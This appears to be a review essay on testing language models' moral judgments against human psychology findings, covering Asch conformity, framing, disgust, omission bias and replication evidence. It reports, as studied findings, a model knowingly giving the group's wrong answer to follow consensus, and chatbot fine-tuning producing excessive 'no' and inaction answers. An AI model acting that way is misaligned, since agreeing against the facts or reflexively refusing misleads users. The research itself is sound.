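OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt didn't name the experiment. When told that this was a replication of the Asch experiment, the model gave the group's wrong answer in 83.3 percent of trials with lines and 39.2 percent with symbols. In some of these answers, it stated the correct length and then wrote that it was following the consensus, so it hadn't misjudged the lines. An evaluator who ran only the version that named the experiment would have reported that the model conforms more than twice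 as often as people.

The table shows gpt-oss-120B's results on four effects. Anchoring is how far an arbitrary number shifts the model's later estimate, where 0 means no shift and 1 means a shift all the way to the number. Framing is the difference in how often the model prefers a sure outcome when the options are described as gains instead of losses. Sunk cost is how much more often the model continues a failing project after money has been spent on it.

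| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | about 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Anchoring | about 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | about 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | about 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Anchoring doesn't depend on the name. The model's estimates followed the arbitrary number for invented quantities but not for quantities it could answer correctly. Bose points out that using the number could be sensible for invented quantities, because the prompt contained no other information about them. Framing does depend on the name, and the effect was larger with invented content. The model can't simply have recalled the textbook percentages, but it may have learned the general rule that people in framing experiments treat gains and losses differently.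 Bose used only one scenario of each kind, so the larger effect might be specific to the invented scenario.

Two Llama models almost never conformed, whether or not the prompt named the experiment. When Bose added a sentence describing the model as warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2 percent of the trials that named the experiment and used lines, but in only 3.8 percent of those that named it and used symbols. One would expect that drop if the model had learned about Asch's lines in particular. With the same added sentence, gpt-oss-120B still conformed in 85.8 percent of the trials that named the experiment and used symbols.

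Naming the experiment may also have prompted the model to conform, because the name "Asch conformity experiment" contains the word "conformity". Bose suggests testing this by giving the task a wrong name in the prompt, such as a study of anchoring, but hasn't yet run the test. If the model then stopped conforming, that would mean it had been following the label.

### Do models notice when a familiar moral scenario changes?

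Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each, sometimes a single letter, to give it a very different meaning. For example, cutting off a village elder's beard to shame him became cutting it off to shave him. They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the changed scenarios, and gave both sets to four models.

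Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the changed ones. People's ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points on the nine-point scale, while GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42. When the scenario changed from shaming the elder to shaving him, people's mean rating rose from −2.94 to +0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. The ratings from Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25 points, hardly more than the ordinary Llama model's.

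Schröder and colleagues conclude that the models respond to similar wording more than to similar meaning. Memorized ratings could produce this pattern, but so could treating odd sentences as typing errors. Some of the changed scenarios are very odd, such as one about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito, although the instructions warned that strange wording was intentional. The models are also older, and a current model might respond to the word "shave".

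The finding still matters for anyone who edits a famous vignette to avoid contamination. If the model responds as though it had been given the original, the edit hasn't solved the problem. An evaluator can check for this by making a change that should alter the verdict. If a model gives the same rating to eating one's dead dog and to feeding one's dog, its ratings probably don't depend enough on the new wording for the experiment to work.

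### Has anyone run this test with disgust?

No published study appears to have crossed named and unnamed prompts with textbook and invented vignettes to test whether disgust makes a model's moral judgments harsher. None of Bose's seven experiments concerns disgust.

Tak and colleagues altered their vignettes to reduce contamination, and both emotional prompts and steering toward disgust still increased condemnation, which makes recall of particular vignettes a less likely explanation. But they compared emotions and ways of inducing them, so their results don't show how much the effect would change if a prompt named the original experiment. They also report effects as Hedges' g, and uniform answers inflate g just as they inflate d. Saim and Jiang didn't name an experiment either, but their instruction to consider how much acceptability changes may have worked as a partial label.

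Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, tested something closer to incidental emotion. They put short, morally irrelevant stories, including one about a foul smell, before moral questions, without telling the models that this was a psychology experiment. In one test, four models judged 500 everyday situations as good, acceptable or wrong. Unpleasant stories made "wrong" verdicts more likely, by as much as 48 percentage points in the small model Gemma 3 4B. The effects were smaller in GPT-4.1. On longer dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", the models didn't shift in a consistent direction.

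At least some models judge more harshly after reading irrelevant unpleasant text, even when the prompt names no experiment. The effect may not be specific to disgust, because Shaw and colleagues pooled the foul-smell story with other unpleasant ones. The models may also be applying a learned belief about how people behave in a bad mood. In its written reasoning about what to do in one scenario, Qwen3-4B wrote that the user might be "in a bad mood" because of an untidy roommate. Telling models to ignore irrelevant circumstances didn't reliably reduce the effect.

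A full test would give a model both disgusting and neutral introductions in all four versions of Bose's design. Naming the experiment might make a model stricter in general, so the evaluator should compare the shifts caused by disgust:

effect of naming = (disgust − neutral) when named − (disgust − neutral) when unnamed

An evaluator could estimate the effect of familiar content with the same subtraction, using textbook and invented vignettes instead of named and unnamed prompts. Each version would need dozens of vignettes, since even the original hypnosis effect appeared clearly in only two of six. The evaluator should also count refusals. In Bose's experiment on favoritism between groups, gpt-oss-120B refused up to 24 percent of the time, depending on the condition, so the remaining answers weren't comparable. Vignettes about incest could cause the same problem.

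If disgust increased condemnation only when the prompt named the experiment, the model would probably be reproducing a result it had read about or inferred from the prompt. An effect limited to the textbook vignettes would suggest recall. An effect that also appeared with invented vignettes and no mention of the experiment would be more general, but it could still come from a common belief about disgust. To test for that, the evaluator could tell the model that disgust has been found to make people more lenient. If its condemnation ratings then fell, the model would be following what it had been told about people.

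Disgust is a better subject for this test than conformity or framing, because conformity and framing effects are well established in people, and a model that shows them might have learned them from ordinary human behavior. In the large bitter-drink replication, disgust moved people's ratings by less than two points out of 100 compared with water. If disgust raised a model's ratings by ten points in unnamed prompts with invented vignettes, the effect would be much closer to the published claims about people than to the result of that replication.

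## When does a difference from people count as misalignment?

A model that became ten points harsher under disgust would clearly differ from people. Whether that difference is a fault depends on what the model is for and whether disgust ought to affect its moral judgments.

### Imitating people and advising them

Some researchers want language models to stand in for people in experiments and surveys, and Centaur's training on millions of human responses serves that purpose. A stand-in has to reproduce human errors too. For example, a health agency might test a vaccine leaflet on simulated patients before printing it. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1990 study in which Ritov and Baron found that people became more reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine's risk was ambiguous. If the model is made more rational and its simulated patients lack this reluctance, the agency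 will overestimate how many real patients will accept the vaccine.

A patient who asks a model whether to have the vaccine needs sound judgment rather than an imitation of how people judge. Advice that shares the patient's hesitation adds nothing, and it could do harm if it exaggerates that hesitation. The case for sound judgment over imitation is strongest when people would reject the influence on their own judgment. For example, a transplant committee wouldn't want its ranking of patients to depend on a smell in the meeting room, even if every human committee's ranking did.

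Tak and colleagues recognize both aims, but one score for "human alignment" can't serve both. Let m be how far some factor shifts the model's ratings, h how far it shifts people's, and r how far it would shift a careful judge's. Then

simulation error = |m − h|

judgment error = |m − r|

Suppose an irrelevant factor shifts people's ratings by 10 points, and r is zero. One model's ratings don't shift, and another's shift by 20 points in the same direction. Both models have a simulation error of 10, but their judgment errors are 0 and 20. An evaluator who reports only simulation error gives both models the same score, even though the first lacks the human bias and the second doubles it.

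### Is there any standard other than human judgment?

Finding r is hard because nobody can detect wrongness independently of human judgment. An evaluator who calls a common human response a bias is also relying on human judgment, usually their own or that of a few philosophers, and it isn't obvious why a developer's view of organ transplants should count for more than the public's. On this view, a large and representative sample of people is the best test we have. Much of the field works as if that were true. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 52 compare models' verdicts with some reference standard, such as the ratings of crowdworkers or experts.

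The usual argument against treating majority judgment as the standard is that a majority can be wrong, as majorities that accepted slavery were. A majority can also contradict itself when none of its members do. Suppose three people judge a driver who hit a cyclist, and all agree that the driver is to blame only if the driver was careless and the driver's actions caused the injury. The first thinks both are true. The second thinks the driver was careless but didn't cause the injury, and the third thinks the driver caused the injury but wasn't careless. Two of the three then say the driver was careless, two say the driver caused the injury, and two say the driver isn't to blame, so a model that matched the majority on every question would contradict itself.

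Snoswell and colleagues cite work by Christian List and Philip Pettit on this problem. They also argue that reasonable people disagree on most complicated moral questions, so no way of combining their answers yields a ground truth.

Neither argument requires a source of moral truth outside human judgment, because people can correct their own judgments. Few people who learned that a smell had made them harsher toward Dan would defend the extra harshness. Their view of what should affect their rating is also a human judgment, and it is a better guide to r than the rating itself. An evaluator could ask raters which factors should count, as well as measuring which ones do. The defender of the human standard is right that human judgment is the only source available, but not every measured human effect should be a target.

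### Two questions about any factor

So an evaluator needs to know whether the effect is well established in people, and whether the factor should influence a careful judge. The evaluator can answer only the first question by measurement. The table applies both questions to four factors.

| Factor | Well established in people? | Should it influence a careful judge? | A model that responds to it | A model that doesn't |
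|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated smell | No | No | Unlike people, and a worse judge | Like people, and a sound judge |
| Actor's remorse | More for punishment than for ratings of the act | Yes for blame, less clearly for the act | May be reading well; resemblance uncertain | May be missing something; resemblance uncertain |
| Omission bias | Yes, in many dilemmas | Usually not, though philosophers disagree | Like people if the size is right, but probably a worse judge | Unlike people, but probably a better judge |
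| Whether harm was intended | Yes | Yes | Like people and a sound judge, if the size is right | Unlike people, and a worse judge |

Intention is the simplest case. People blame a nurse who gives a fatal dose on purpose far more than one who misreads a label, and criminal law draws the same distinction. A model that blamed the two nurses equally would be misaligned in the ordinary sense. Intention is the only one of the four factors for which failing to respond as people do is enough to call a model misaligned. The size of the response still matters, because a model that excused every accident would be ignoring carelessness.

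Replications have failed to show that a disgusting smell makes people's moral judgments harsher. A model that gives harsher ratings because of a smell therefore fails both as a stand-in for people and as a judge, since the smell has no bearing on whether an act is wrong. A scoring rule like the one in *Sparks of Rationality*, which rewards harsher ratings under disgust, gives that model a higher score.

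For remorse, the answer depends on what the judge is asked to rate. Regret can't change whether buying the puppy was wrong, but it bears on how much blame the buyer deserves. Both questions are unsettled for most of the narrator's emotions, so it is too early to say whether the gap that Saim and Jiang report is misalignment.

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by failing to act. When a language model shares this or another human bias, the match may be a bad sign. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Road Rage Against the Machine* that people and language models share a bias toward blaming driverless cars. A test of how closely models resemble people would count that as a success, whether or not the cars deserve the extra blame.

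### A human bias that models exaggerate

The main evidence on omission bias in models comes from *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), which includes the study of 285 people and 22 dilemmas mentioned earlier. The researchers asked models either to emulate a person's decision or to advise on it. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). Thirteen of the dilemmas set good and bad consequences against a moral rule, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, such as whether a household should save water in a drought.

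In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more strongly than people. Dolan reports that they preferred inaction whether or not acting broke a moral rule, which looks more like a preference for leaving things alone than a principle about harm. Many philosophers think that killing is worse than letting die, so a judge who treats acts and omissions differently needn't be making a mistake, but this defends inaction only when acting would break a moral rule.

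The models were more altruistic than people in the problems about group interests, which makes them poor stand-ins for people. It is much less clear that this makes them bad advisers, although an adviser can recommend too much self-sacrifice.

A second, preregistered study with 474 people replicated the omission bias and also found that most models leaned toward answering "no", so their decision could flip when the question was reversed. A third study, with 491 people, found both biases in the models' answers to everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the difference between "yes" and "no" wordings was 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 in the four models.

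Distance from people is a poor measure of fault. The least biased model was 5.2 points away from people. A model with no such bias would be almost as far away, at 4.6 points, but would give the same advice however the user phrased the question. No moral theory makes the right decision depend on whether the question calls for a "yes" or a "no", so r is zero here and only the first model has a problem. An excess may also do more damage in a model than in a person, because millions of people can consult the same model, and its errors won't cancel out as those of many different friends might.

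"Amplified" isn't always the right word, either, because models can show an omission bias where people show hardly any. On questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job you hate that helps many people, 404 Media reports that people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it meant acting. The models also chose it about half the time when it meant acting, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant doing nothing. An evaluator who relied on the general finding that people have an omission bias would have wrongly expected people to show one on these questions.

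The models may not have learned the bias from people. In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version fine-tuned as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, but neither Centaur nor the version without fine-tuning did. This is only one family of models, but the result suggests that training on what developers and users consider good answers produced the bias. 404 Media quotes the paper's warning that the intuitions of laypeople and developers "can be a bad guide to moral AI". If so, asking more people to rate the chatbot's answers wouldn't necessarily fix the bias.

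*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* raises a reasonable objection to removing every such bias. It argues that people's mental shortcuts often work well, and suggests choosing which ones a model should keep by how well they work in practice. A leaning toward inaction might be sensible in an adviser that knows little about the user's life and can't undo a bad decision. It is harder to defend when rewording the question reverses the result of inaction.

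### Testing a model against itself

A consistency test changes a detail of a scenario that shouldn't affect the verdict and checks whether the verdict stays the same. It doesn't depend on an effect found in people, so it works even where the psychology is disputed. Lee and colleagues built such a test for omission bias from 218 scenarios. In one, a deer is badly injured and a friend could put it down. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether you will have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Answering "no" leaves the deer alive and suffering in the first version but lets it die in the second. A model that answers "no" to both has no stable view on whether the deer should be put down, and Lee and colleagues count that pair of answers as omission bias.

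Omission bias rates in eight models ranged from 6 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent in Gemma 3 12B. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B gave consistent pairs of answers 44 and 46 percent of the time, below the 50 percent expected from random answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the opposite mistake more often, answering "yes" to both versions in 23 percent of scenarios, so an evaluator who looked only at omission bias would have missed most of its inconsistency.

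Lee and colleagues selected scenarios on which a language model gave conflicting judgments when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. The average rate was 30 percent on these scenarios and about 17 percent on a random sample of all their scenarios, so the published rates describe hard cases. A bigger difficulty is that "no" means inaction in both versions. A model biased toward the word "no" would get the same score as one biased toward inaction, and Cheung and colleagues had already found that models are biased toward "no". Adding versions in which "yes" means inaction ("Will you let your friend go ahead?") would distinguish the two biases.

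Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several such causes in ten newer models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. The basic score is the probability that a model backs a course of action when "yes" is the answer that backs it, minus the probability when "no" is. A consistent model scores zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without written reasoning, scored −0.91 when the prompt listed "yes" before "no", which means it answered "no" to almost everything. Huang's figures imply a score of −0.49 with the order reversed. The effect of the word is the average of the two, and the effect of the order is half the difference:

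word = (−0.91 − 0.49) / 2 = −0.70

position = (−0.91 + 0.49) / 2 = −0.21

The model tended to choose the word "no" and, less strongly, whichever option came last. When Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced everything else, the model showed almost no tendency to reject or affirm what the question proposed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, by contrast, had a basic score of only −0.08, so it would pass an ordinary flipped-question test, but with neutral labels it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (+0.42).

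An evaluator who saw only Sonnet 4.5's first score might have called the model morally cautious. Huang found that such artifacts mostly disappear when the model states its decision in its own words and a second model records it. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers. The artifacts were largest in dilemmas where the model was nearly undecided, so a consistency test made of easy questions will make almost any model look consistent.

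Saim and Jiang's second dataset allows a consistency test for emotion. It consists of 1,008 claims about what people deserve, in groups of four that differ by a few words. Two claims in each group are reasonable and two are not. All four get the same emotion, so a model that simply raises or lowers every rating by the same amount does no harm to the comparison. What matters is the gap G between the mean rating of the reasonable claims and the mean rating of the unreasonable ones. A contrast collapse occurs when the emotion makes the gap smaller:

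|G with emotion| < |G original|

A contrast flip occurs when the gap changes sign. In Saim and Jiang's example, the reasonable claims start with a mean of 5.5 and the unreasonable ones with a mean of 3.0. After a negative emotion is added, the means are 4.0 and 4.5:

G original = 5.5 − 3.0 = +2.5

G with emotion = 4.0 − 4.5 = −0.5

The gap has both shrunk and changed sign, so this counts as a collapse and a flip. The table shows the percentage of groups in which each happened.

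| Model | Flip, positive emotion | Flip, negative emotion | Collapse, positive emotion | Collapse, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 20 | 37 | 51 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 18 | 19 | 52 | 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14 | 16 | 36 | 42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7 | 7 | 26 | 50 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 3 | 4 | 26 | 44 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 3 | 4 | 18 | 58 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 3 | 18 | 30 |

Flip rates ranged from 3 to 20 percent. If a model rates an entitled demand above a justified one because the speaker is sad, that is a fault even if people do the same. But Saim and Jiang describe no neutral control, in which the claims get a harmless rewording instead of an emotion, so nobody knows how many of these groups would have flipped anyway. Each mean covers only two ratings, so two one-point changes can reverse a half-point gap. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*,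 found that moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". The low temperature that Saim and Jiang used doesn't protect against this sensitivity.

The definitions add to the uncertainty. Taken literally, the formula for a flip also includes cases where the gap falls to exactly zero and cases where the model started with the wrong order and corrected it. Collapse is even weaker evidence, because even a tiny reduction in the gap qualifies. If random changes widened and narrowed large gaps equally often, close to half of the groups could collapse without any effect of emotion.

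Random instability can't explain everything, since it has no preferred direction. Negative emotions generally lowered the ratings of reasonable claims by more than those of unreasonable ones, which narrows the gap systematically. Part of that may be a floor effect, as claims already rated near 1 can't fall much further. To find out how much is due to emotion, an evaluator could add "On a Tuesday" to the same claims and calculate

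excess flips = flip rate with emotion − flip rate with neutral wording

Adding negative emotion flipped 16 percent of GPT-OSS-20B's groups. If the neutral phrase flipped 12 percent, that result would look much less like a response to emotion. It would still be a poor result for the model, but the remedy would be different.

Consistency tests still require someone to decide which changes are irrelevant, and people dispute whether a change in remorse is. A model can also pass these tests while being consistently wrong, for example by approving of every euthanasia and every bribe however the evaluator phrases the question.

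### Judging the reasons as well as the verdict

Two models could both rate Dan as blameless, one because he did nothing wrong and the other because it gives low numbers to any story about a school. If Dan took a bribe to choose a topic, only the first model would blame him. In the *Nature* paper *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026), including May, define moral performance as the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, and moral competence as the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. They argue that evaluators need to know about a model's competence to predict its future behavior, and they call for tests designed to make the model fail as well as tests that confirm what it can do.

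Snoswell and colleagues would test whether a model is reasonable, in the way people in a diverse society expect each other to be, rather than look for a correct verdict. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can justify them adequately, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. Nearly half of the papers in their survey collect justifications from models, and 39 percent assess the quality of the reasoning, but none checks whether the justification a model gives actually produced its verdict.

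That check is important because fluent justifications are easy to produce. The hypnotized volunteer who called Dan a "popularity-seeking snob" also gave a reason. An evaluator can test a model's stated reason by changing that detail in the scenario and getting a new verdict. Suppose a model condemns the parent who cut off a daughter's internet and explains that she had no warning. The evaluator adds that the parent had warned her for weeks. If the rating doesn't change, the lack of warning probably wasn't the reason. If the rating changes when the evaluator adds "Feeling sadness", which the explanation never mentioned, something outside the explanation is affecting the verdict.

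Short vignettes may also make emotion look more important than it is. Snoswell and colleagues complain that nearly all evaluations give the model only details that matter. In Saim and Jiang's vignettes, the emotion is one of very few details and comes at or near the start of a single sentence, so a reader could fairly assume that it is relevant. Snoswell and colleagues propose giving models long, unfiltered records instead and testing whether they notice what is morally important. If a model picked the narrator's mood out of ten pages of messages and based its verdict on it, the fault would be much clearer.

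Evaluating reasons still requires a standard. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, an overview from the group to which two of the survey's three authors belong, observes that benchmarks define moral competence differently and so reach different conclusions about what models can do. People disagree about reasons as well as verdicts, although they disagree very little about whether a smell counts as a moral reason. Snoswell and colleagues suggest breaking moral reasoning into steps, under several moral theories, and comparing models with human experts at each step. This would again require a human baseline, and a panel of four experts would be as small a sample as four annotators.

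## How should an evaluator choose a reference finding?

Psychologists have published thousands of effects that an evaluator could use as a reference finding. The following procedure should rule out the unsuitable ones before anyone tests the model.

1. *State the claim.* The evaluator writes down who is judging, what differs between the two conditions, and what the judges rate. "Disgust makes people harsher" is too vague. In the bitter-drink replication, the answer depended on whether the comparison was with water or with fruit punch.

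2. *Find the best human estimate.* The evaluator searches for later replications and takes the effect size from the strongest evidence, which is rarely the paper that made the effect famous.

3. *Check that the treatment carries over to text.* A model can read a trolley dilemma in the same words as people did. It can't drink anything, so an effect of taste needs a substitute, and the human estimate may not apply to the substitute.

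4. *Fix a margin.* The evaluator chooses, in rating points, the smallest difference that would matter in the model's intended use.

5. *Run controls.* A known-effect control makes a change that should alter any competent judge's ratings. A no-effect control makes a change that shouldn't.

6. *Decide what each outcome will mean.* The evaluator writes down a conclusion for every pattern of results, including an unclear one, before collecting any data.

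Each effect needs its own margin. Bose fixed a human baseline for each experiment in advance and initially planned to score every effect against one tolerance band. But any band wide enough to be defensible for five very different effects was too permissive to tell them apart, so Bose dropped the score and reported each effect separately.

The evaluator should also fix the model's settings in advance. When Saynova and colleagues changed only the temperature, three significant effects reversed direction and remained significant. An evaluator who saw such results first could pick the temperature that gave the preferred conclusion. Reuel and colleagues' framework for reporting AI evaluations includes preregistration but leaves commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, so the evaluator needs to file the plan in a public registry, as psychologists do.

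### Ranking the human evidence

The table ranks five kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest, using disgust as the example.

| Kind of evidence | Example | Effect on moral judgment (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered replication in several laboratories | Bitter drink against water, 1,137 people in the whole study | 0.10 |
| Large replication by one team | Written memory, 1,412 people in two samples | No detectable direct effect |
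| Meta-analysis corrected for publication bias | 31 published experiments | −0.01 |
| Uncorrected meta-analysis | 50 experiments | 0.11 |
| Single original study | Bitter drink against water, 57 people in the whole study | 1.09 |

The best reference findings come from replications in several laboratories, because the researchers commit to their analysis in advance and report every result. Using several teams also reduces the risk that one team's mistake determines the result. A large replication by a single team has most of these advantages if the team registered its plan.

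Large replications rank above meta-analyses, even those corrected for publication bias, mainly because of the evidence in *Comparing Meta-Analyses and Pre-Registered Multiple Labs Replication Projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020). The paper compares published meta-analyses with multi-laboratory replications of the same 15 psychological effects. The meta-analyses gave estimates about three times as large as the replications did. Kvarven and colleagues also tried several corrections for publication bias, but the corrected estimates were still considerably larger.

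Single original studies rank last because their effects so often shrink when replicated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, the newest large estimate, found that about 49 percent of the 58 psychology papers replicated. Their median effect fell from a correlation of 0.29 to 0.11, or roughly from d = 0.6 to d = 0.2. An evaluator who planned a human sample around the original effect would need seven or eight times as many people to detect the smaller one.

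The replication rate depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to all the papers they could, and the rate ranged from 29 to 75 percent. The highest figure comes from pooling the original result with the replication, so the original counts as evidence for itself. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect lies inside the replication's confidence interval. The low figure is more relevant if the evaluator intends to compare effect sizes, because an effect can replicate in direction and still be far smaller than its published value.

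### What could be wrong with this ranking?

The gap that Kvarven and colleagues found doesn't make meta-analyses useless. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalyzed the same 15 effects and found that those with larger meta-analytic averages also had larger replication effects (a correlation of 0.72). The best-fitting line was

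replication effect = −0.18 + 0.80 × meta-analytic effect

For a meta-analytic average of 0.39, the line predicts a replication effect of 0.13, a third as large. The predicted effect reaches zero at an average of about 0.22. The uncorrected average for disgust is only 0.11, so the line predicts that a large replication would find no effect. The prediction is rough because the line is fitted to only fifteen effects, but an evaluator who has only a meta-analysis can use it as a warning.

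Lewis and colleagues also doubt that publication bias explains the whole gap. They assumed the worst case, in which journals publish nonsignificant results only by accident, and excluded every significant result in the expected direction. In the 13 meta-analyses where they could do this, the average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17. In eight of the 13, the remaining effect was still larger than the replication effect.

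Their other explanation is that a direct replication can fail because its materials no longer work. In one of the 15 effects, imagining a pleasant meeting with a member of another group is supposed to make people more willing to have a real one. The original participants were non-Muslim British students who imagined meeting a British Muslim. In the replication, 34 of 35 sites kept Muslims as the other group, although prejudice against Muslims probably differs across the nine countries where the sites were located. Researchers whose studies were included in the meta-analysis had chosen groups that suited their own countries.

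Small details of procedure can matter even when a theory gives no reason to expect it. Lewis describes an experiment on how people learn categories in which the original effect was 1.49 and the first replication found 0.17. Lewis and Frank then removed minor departures from the original procedure over successive replications, and the last of five found 0.71. An evaluator who stopped at the first replication would have dismissed a fairly large effect.

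This objection is easy to raise after any failed replication, so it needs its own test. *Many Labs 2* asked the original experimenters beforehand which conditions might matter, but accounting for their answers rarely recovered an effect. One experiment had reported that people expect higher American sales for a phone called the P97 than for one called the P17. The original experimenters had used paper, in case the number keys on a keyboard influenced people. At the 11 sites that also used paper, the effect was −0.01.

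In another experiment, local context did matter. People placed a rich or poor person on the map of an imaginary city, and Americans put the rich person further north (d = 1.03). People in Hong Kong put the rich person further south (d = −0.55), which matches where wealthy people live there. But this experiment was the exception. Across all 28 effects, knowing which effect was tested helped greatly in predicting a sample's result, while knowing which sample it was hardly helped.

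For disgust, an evaluator can check directly whether the materials made participants feel disgusted. The bitter drink did so in the replication, so a failure to induce disgust probably doesn't explain its result. The Japanese replication with written memories was large but failed this check, so a smaller study with a working treatment would be better evidence.

A finding can also replicate even if its explanation is wrong. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its replication may share a confound. If the toilet scene from *Trainspotting* made people judge more harshly in every laboratory, they might still be reacting to the addict's behavior instead of the filth. The ranking therefore helps the evaluator judge the size of an effect, but the evaluator has to judge its cause separately.

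Using language models to choose the findings they will be tested against would be circular, since the models would favor the findings they already reproduce. They may still help psychologists decide what to replicate, and Saynova and colleagues suggest using them to flag studies that deserve another look. The program that produced the 164-paper study also examined how well humans and machines predict replication, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

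### Which moral effects have better records?

Some effects on moral judgment or related judgments have replicated in samples of thousands of people. The table lists four from *Many Labs 2*.

| Effect | People | Result in the replication | Replication d (95% interval) | Original d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A harmful side effect seems more intentional than a helpful one | 7,982 | 5.34 against 2.17 out of 7 | 1.75 (1.70 to 1.80) | 1.45 |
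| Diverting a train that will kill one person seems more permissible than pushing someone in front of it | 6,842 | 71% against 17% | 1.35 (1.28 to 1.41) | 2.50 |
| Killing as a side effect seems more permissible than killing as a means, in more closely matched stories | 7,923 | 64% against 53% | 0.25 (0.20 to 0.30) | 0.34 |
| A man who harms a baby seems more responsible than a baby who harms a man | 8,002 | 5.41 against 3.77 out of 7 | 0.95 (0.91 to 1.00) | 0.80 |

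The side-effect effect comes from stories in which someone knows an action will have a side effect, doesn't care, and goes ahead. It was significant in 95 percent of the samples. Judging that a side effect was intentional isn't itself a moral verdict, but people also blamed the person for a harmful side effect far more than they praised them for a helpful one (6.03 against 2.54).

The closely matched trolley stories make a harder test. The difference between them is real in the combined sample but was significant in only 18 percent of the individual samples, which had about 130 people each. An evaluator who recruited 130 raters to confirm this effect would probably fail and might wrongly conclude that people don't distinguish the stories.

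Experimental philosophy, which uses surveys and experiments to study how people think about philosophical questions, also has a fairly good replication record. In *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, Cova, Strickland and colleagues (2018) organized 20 teams in eight countries to repeat 40 studies published between 2003 and 2015. About 70 percent replicated. Daily Nous' *Experimental Philosophy and the Replication Crisis* compares this with about 35 percent in an earlier psychology project, and lists as possible reasons that the field's early effects were large and its studies cost little to run again. Many of these studies also use short written stories, so an evaluator can give a model the same text that people read.

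An evaluator has to look up the replication record of the particular effect, because a field's average replication rate doesn't show whether any one finding is reliable. In the project, differences between demographic groups had a low replication rate. But one study that failed to replicate there, about how people in different cultures understand names, has replicated several other times.

The best-replicated moral effects are also among the most famous, which raises the risk of contamination. Familiarity with a task already affects people's responses. In *Many Labs 2*, 57 percent of the participants who answered a question about familiarity said they knew the trolley task that involves pushing someone, and the effect was smaller among them (1.20) than among everyone else (1.47). A language model's training data almost certainly describes the task many times.

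A model that gives the usual human answers to a famous dilemma has therefore passed an easy test, because it could have learned those answers. Failing is more informative, although safety training could make a model refuse or answer cautiously even if it knows what people say. The evaluator can keep the structure of the side-effect stories and invent new companies, products and consequences. The new stories need their own human ratings, because the effect may not be 1.75 in them.

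Findings that failed to replicate can also be useful, because they can show when a model's judgments don't match people's responses. One well-known experiment reported that people wanted cleaning products more after copying out a story about sabotaging a coworker than after copying out one about helping a coworker (d = 1.02). *Many Labs 2* found an effect of 0.00 in 7,001 people, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.04. If a model rates soap higher after the sabotage story, it is reproducing either the published claim or a common idea about guilt, not the way people responded.

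### When does the evaluator need new human data?

A published estimate is enough when the model receives the same text as the human participants, the effect has replicated in several samples, and the evaluator wants to compare only the direction and rough size of the shift. The trolley contrasts meet these conditions, but contamination is still a problem.

An evaluator needs a new human sample after any substantial change to the materials, such as rewriting the vignettes to make them unfamiliar, replacing a smell with a written description, or asking about acceptability instead of blame. The published number no longer applies because it was measured with different materials. The evaluator also needs new data when the only human evidence is an original study or an uncorrected meta-analysis, and when comparing the verdicts themselves, because raters in another country or decade may have found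 the same act more or less acceptable.

The new raters should see the same items as the model, with the same wording and scale. They should also complete the known-effect control. If careful raters don't distinguish harmful from helpful side effects, something is wrong with the stories or the raters, and a weak response to disgust in the same session is little evidence about the disgust effect.

Saim and Jiang were right to collect their own ratings, because no published experiment covers a puppy buyer's remorse. For a treatment this specific, a larger panel of raters would be more useful than any famous finding.

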